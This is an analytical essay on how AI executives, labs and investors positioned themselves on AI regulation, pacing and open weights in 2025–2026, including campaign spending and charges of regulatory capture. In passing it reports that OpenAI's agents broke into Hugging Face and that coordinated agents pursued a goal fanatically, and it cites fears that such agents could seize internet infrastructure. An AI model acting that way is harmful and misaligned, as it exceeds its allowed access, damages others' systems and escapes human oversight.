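Zuckerberg had long championed open release, but in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. The same month, Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Parekh writes that Huang and Amodei took opposite sides on China and open source throughout 2026.

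Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published a roadmap for federal legislation in late 2025. The firm asked Congress to punish harmful uses of AI instead of restricting its development, and to let states regulate only harmful uses.

Anthropic has made the most detailed proposals. In June 2025 its CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed a Republican plan to ban state AI laws for ten years, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A year later the company called for compulsory third-party testing and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

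| Actor | Testing or licensing | Federal override | Open weights | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For compulsory measures (2026) | For (2025) | Releases some, keeps the best closed | Altman for (2026) |
| Anthropic | For, with power to block models (2026) | Against, except as a minimum standard (2025, 2026) | At odds with Huang (2026) | For, but against a pause (2026) |
| Google | Hassabis for, according to Sacks (2026) | For (2025) | Releases some, keeps the best closed | Hassabis for (2026) |
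| Meta | Refused the European code (2025) | Unclear | For, with exceptions (2025) | Zuckerberg against, by press accounts (2026) |
| Nvidia | Unclear | For (2025) | For (2026) | Huang against, by press accounts (2026) |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against (2025) | For (2025) | For (2025) | Against (2025) |

Andreessen Horowitz gives the accelerationist answer to all four questions. It also invests in young AI companies, which benefit from light rules and free models, so its commercial interests predict the same answers. OpenAI and Google give the answers the corporate profile predicts for labs near the front of the race.

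Anthropic's answers fit the utopian profile. A leading lab that cared only about profit would give nearly all the same answers, but it would probably want federal law to override state laws. Anthropic opposed this, and the resulting conflict with the White House was a disadvantage for the company. Commercial motives could still explain its opposition, however. Anthropic had already backed state transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, and it already published most of what such laws require, so strict state laws would burden it less than a secretive rival.

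### OpenAI changes its mind twice

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. By March 2025 OpenAI was instead proposing a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would protect participating firms from state rules. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

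OpenAI then returned to its earlier position and called for mandatory measures on 9 September 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). Three days later Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", and promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

Altman's hopes for AGI stayed much the same throughout, so they cannot explain his two reversals. Politics explains the first well. In 2023 many senators wanted to regulate AI, and OpenAI, as the clear leader, had little to fear from a licence that newcomers would struggle to get. By 2025 the Trump administration wanted fewer rules. Politics explains the second reversal less well, because Trump opposed the slowdown that Altman endorsed. But by then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Florida was suing the company. A firm in that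 position may prefer federal rules to whatever a court decides.

### Amodei's two plans

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that groups of agents could pursue a goal fanatically. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

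He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later systems. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, an extra year or two would now be very useful, because researchers can see in current models many of the ways AI can go wrong.

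His plan has three steps: labs would let outside evaluators work inside them, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. The second needs the government's help, partly because agreements between competitors to restrain their products can break antitrust law.

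At the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators would work inside the labs.
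- A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Parekh reports that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the waiting period. On the dominance view, a lab turns a small lead into an unbeatable one by having its best model build the next. A compulsory wait interrupts that process, so the leading lab has the most to lose from it. Someone who wanted to win the race outright would not propose such a wait unless they expected to evade it or doubted that the lead would grow.

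Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the safety claim without defending it and does not explain how the company would discover that it was wrong. thezvi also wants him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined. His answer would help to classify him, since a utopian who races only because others do should say yes, unless they think the benefits are worth the remaining risk.

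### Who backed him

Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the September essay, but governments did not. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep America's monopoly. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, thought Amodei's November plan was too weak. He and Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

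Six technology executives signed a voluntary safety agreement with Trump, promising to work with independent auditors. Amodei welcomed the agreement. But according to Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*, Trump said after meeting the executives that the industry could police itself because its leaders "love our country".

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. The United States and China did not sign either. The signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate", but they accepted no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Signing is weak evidence of conviction because it commits signatories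 to so little. Hassabis does not decide Google's policy, since Google did not sign even though he had backed a much more demanding proposal two months earlier.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Since 2025, Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, has accused Anthropic of seeking it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account from a partisan website, traces the accusation. In May 2025 Sacks said Amodei exaggerated legitimate worries to get headlines and that there was an agenda behind it. By October he was accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposed testing body, which he said Hassabis also supported, as a "DMV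 for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in a queue while China overtook the United States.

Sacks made his best argument after the September essay, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow it down themselves. He told them to do so and stop pretending that they needed an antitrust exemption or an approval process that replaced product liability. If they did not slow down, he wrote, everyone would know that their call for a slowdown was another bid for regulatory capture.

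This is a fair test, and the labs have partly passed it. OpenAI was already holding back its largest training run, and in November Anthropic put off its next model by at least six weeks. But Sacks had already explained this outcome in the same post, where he wrote that slowing down was good business because a damaging cyberattack would expose the labs to enormous lawsuits and customers prefer predictable models. He would therefore put carrying on down to cynicism and slowing down to business sense, so neither could count as evidence that the labs were afraid.

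He also underestimates the difficulty. An agreement between the two labs to slow down might break antitrust law, and it would not bind Google, Meta or xAI, though Sacks does not consider those companies to be at the frontier.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described how groups with moral and financial motives can support the same regulation. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not have to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it.

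The theory predicts that a rule with both kinds of supporter will last longer than a rule with only one. It also suggests looking for commercial influence in the details of a rule, because bootleggers care how a ban works, while Baptists mostly just want a ban. A ban on drinking alcohol, for example, would have pleased the Baptists at least as much as a ban on selling it, but would have ruined the bootleggers.

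Andreessen applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI in "Why AI Will Save the World", in June 2023. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from startups and open-source software. He expected the bootleggers to get what they wanted. But opponents of regulation form the same kind of coalition. People who believe that technology saves lives supply the moral argument, and investors and chip sellers supply much of the money; Andreessen belongs to both groups.

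Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's fears are real, but points out that Amodei was asking for a slowdown while his company was winning, preparing to list its shares and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on ever larger models may no longer be the best sales pitch. Karpf thinks that, whatever Amodei's motive, nobody in his position should decide how the industry is regulated.

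### Telling a Baptist from a bootlegger

One way to judge motive is to ask whether a company supported a rule before it stood to profit from it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which argues that pacing would protect the large labs, notes that Amodei asked the Senate for a "testing and auditing regime" in 2023. Anthropic was then two years old and far smaller than Google, so a rule with high fixed costs would have hurt it more. It then mostly campaigned for transparency until June 2026, when it was at or near the front of the field and again called for compulsory testing. Amodei says that the risks had previously been too unclear for precise rules, and that Claude Mythos Preview showed how dangerous a model could be. Anthropic developed that model and reached its leading position at about the same time, so the timing does not show whether risk or commercial advantage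 prompted the change.

The details of Anthropic's proposals are better evidence. Its June framework covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations, an enormous amount of computing, and that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These thresholds exempt small startups, although The American Conservative warns that heavy regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle". Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate, so a startup could reach nearly 1% of Anthropic's revenue before the revenue threshold applied. If Anthropic were using regulation to hold back small competitors, it would have set that threshold much lower. The threshold would still suit Anthropic if it were more worried about OpenAI and Google, since the rules would cover both.

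Liability is a clearer case. A company that wanted regulation for its own protection would ask for compliance to shield it from lawsuits, which is what Sacks said the labs wanted. But in November Amodei wrote that companies should remain responsible for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every regulation. He also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, though both provisions would cost Anthropic money.

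So far they appear only in an essay. Congress has not passed such a law, and when it drafts one, somebody will offer the labs protection from lawsuits and state laws in exchange for accepting testing. Even a sincere supporter might accept that deal if it were the only way to pass the bill. But if Anthropic's lobbyists gave up on liability early in the negotiations and fought hard for rules that burdened its rivals, the commercial explanation would become much more convincing.

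METR, which Amodei names as a suitable evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative reports that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, will receive $1 billion from Anthropic over five years. These ties are a good reason for the government to pick the evaluators, though they do not show that either would hide a problem. The November plan allows for this, since the testers would be public agencies or organisations that the agencies license.

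### Money in the midterms

Both sides spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support AI-friendly candidates of both parties and take the same line on regulation as Sacks. Its filings with the Federal Election Commission show that a few people gave nearly all its money. It raised $50.3 million in 2025, including $12.5 million each from Brockman and his wife Anna, according to NOTUS. Andreessen and his business partner Horowitz together added $25 million early in 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and $25 million from the Brockmans, so three households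 had given 99% of the $75.5 million raised by 31 March.

A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave at least $40 million to an associated organisation, Public First Action, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Anthropic prohibited the use of its money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). But a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on candidates, which weakens the condition.

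The totals in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the vote. Public First's total is self-reported.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
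| Candidates who won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so its higher success rate is not evidence of greater influence. Sledge's analysis of the filings found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and $21.3 million of that concerned Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI safety law. In June, he lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan.

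Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written two of the most far-reaching state AI laws. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in one of the year's biggest surprises. By then two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

Money is normally better evidence than words, but these sums were small for the people who gave them. Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes of all kinds, mainly Republican ones. The spending shows which rules each side wanted but not why, because Andreessen's firm would profit from light regulation and Anthropic might profit from stricter regulation.

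### Greg Brockman

Brockman is hard to fit into any profile. He helped found a nonprofit lab meant to keep AGI safe and out of a dictator's hands, and became the second-largest source of money for a campaign against people who want to regulate it. In the autumn of 2026 he signed Trump's voluntary safety agreement for OpenAI, while Leading the Future was opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development".

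He sees no contradiction. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* summarises a February 2026 WIRED interview in which he said that OpenAI's mission was "bigger than companies" and that he wanted to help the few politicians who supported AI even though the public was turning against it. He and his wife had also given $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump. His largest earlier donation had been $5,400, to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign.

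A utopian who believes that AGI will cure diseases and that OpenAI is the right company to build it could conclude that hostile laws delay the cures. But Brockman's mission once included keeping AGI under control, and it is hard to see how defeating Bores helped with that.

Brockman's finances offer a simpler explanation. His stake in OpenAI is worth almost $30 billion, so a law that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost him nearly $300 million, about 12 times what he and his wife gave Leading the Future. The donation could be a sensible investment for someone with no beliefs about AGI, and at less than a tenth of one percent of his stake, it was too small a sacrifice to prove that he has any. He had already written about both OpenAI's mission and his wish for a billion dollars in his 2017 journal.

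Brockman's beliefs had little to do with what happened next. He and his wife had pledged another $25 million, but many OpenAI employees objected after the Bores race. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on their internal messages. According to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), which relays that reporting, staff warned that the donations were damaging the company's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic. Brockman told them that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more for now.

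He did not say that he had changed his mind about regulation. Anyone judging by his ideology or wealth would have expected him to make the second donation, but someone who knew how easily OpenAI's researchers could find other jobs might have guessed that he wouldn't.

### Profiles as insults

Amodei writes that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. These accusations are hard to reconcile, because a doomer sincerely expects catastrophe, while someone seeking regulatory capture fakes or exaggerates that expectation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative website, combines them by treating Amodei's warnings as a way to get regulation that his friends would administer. It says that Anthropic, its investors, the evaluators and the effective altruist movement form a single web, and reminds readers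 that Bankman-Fried belonged to it.

Some of the connections are real, as METR's funding shows, but the label "effective altruist" is used here in place of an argument about what the evaluators would do. Gebru and Torres's acronym has the same weakness, since a person's friends and funders are a poor guide to what that person now believes. People on more than one side are attacked for their affiliations. Casar said of Leading the Future (LTF) that progressives had "worked hard to make LTF as toxic as AIPAC", the best-known pro-Israel lobby. They seem to have succeeded, since Ron Conway, LTF's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group in October and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

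Labels used like this reveal little about what people believe. If a critic calls every supporter of compulsory testing a doomer, the word does not distinguish a person who puts the risk of extinction at 1% from one who puts it at 90%. It mostly shows which side the critic is on. Self-descriptions are also unreliable, because people who expect a label to hurt them will avoid it whether or not it fits. Amodei had a political reason to deny being a doomer, and Brockman had one to say that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation".

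Labels such as "pro-innovation" can mislead even donors. Leading the Future's spokesman told Axios in July that the group was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Donalds won and came out in favour of the kind of state AI regulation that the group's donors oppose.
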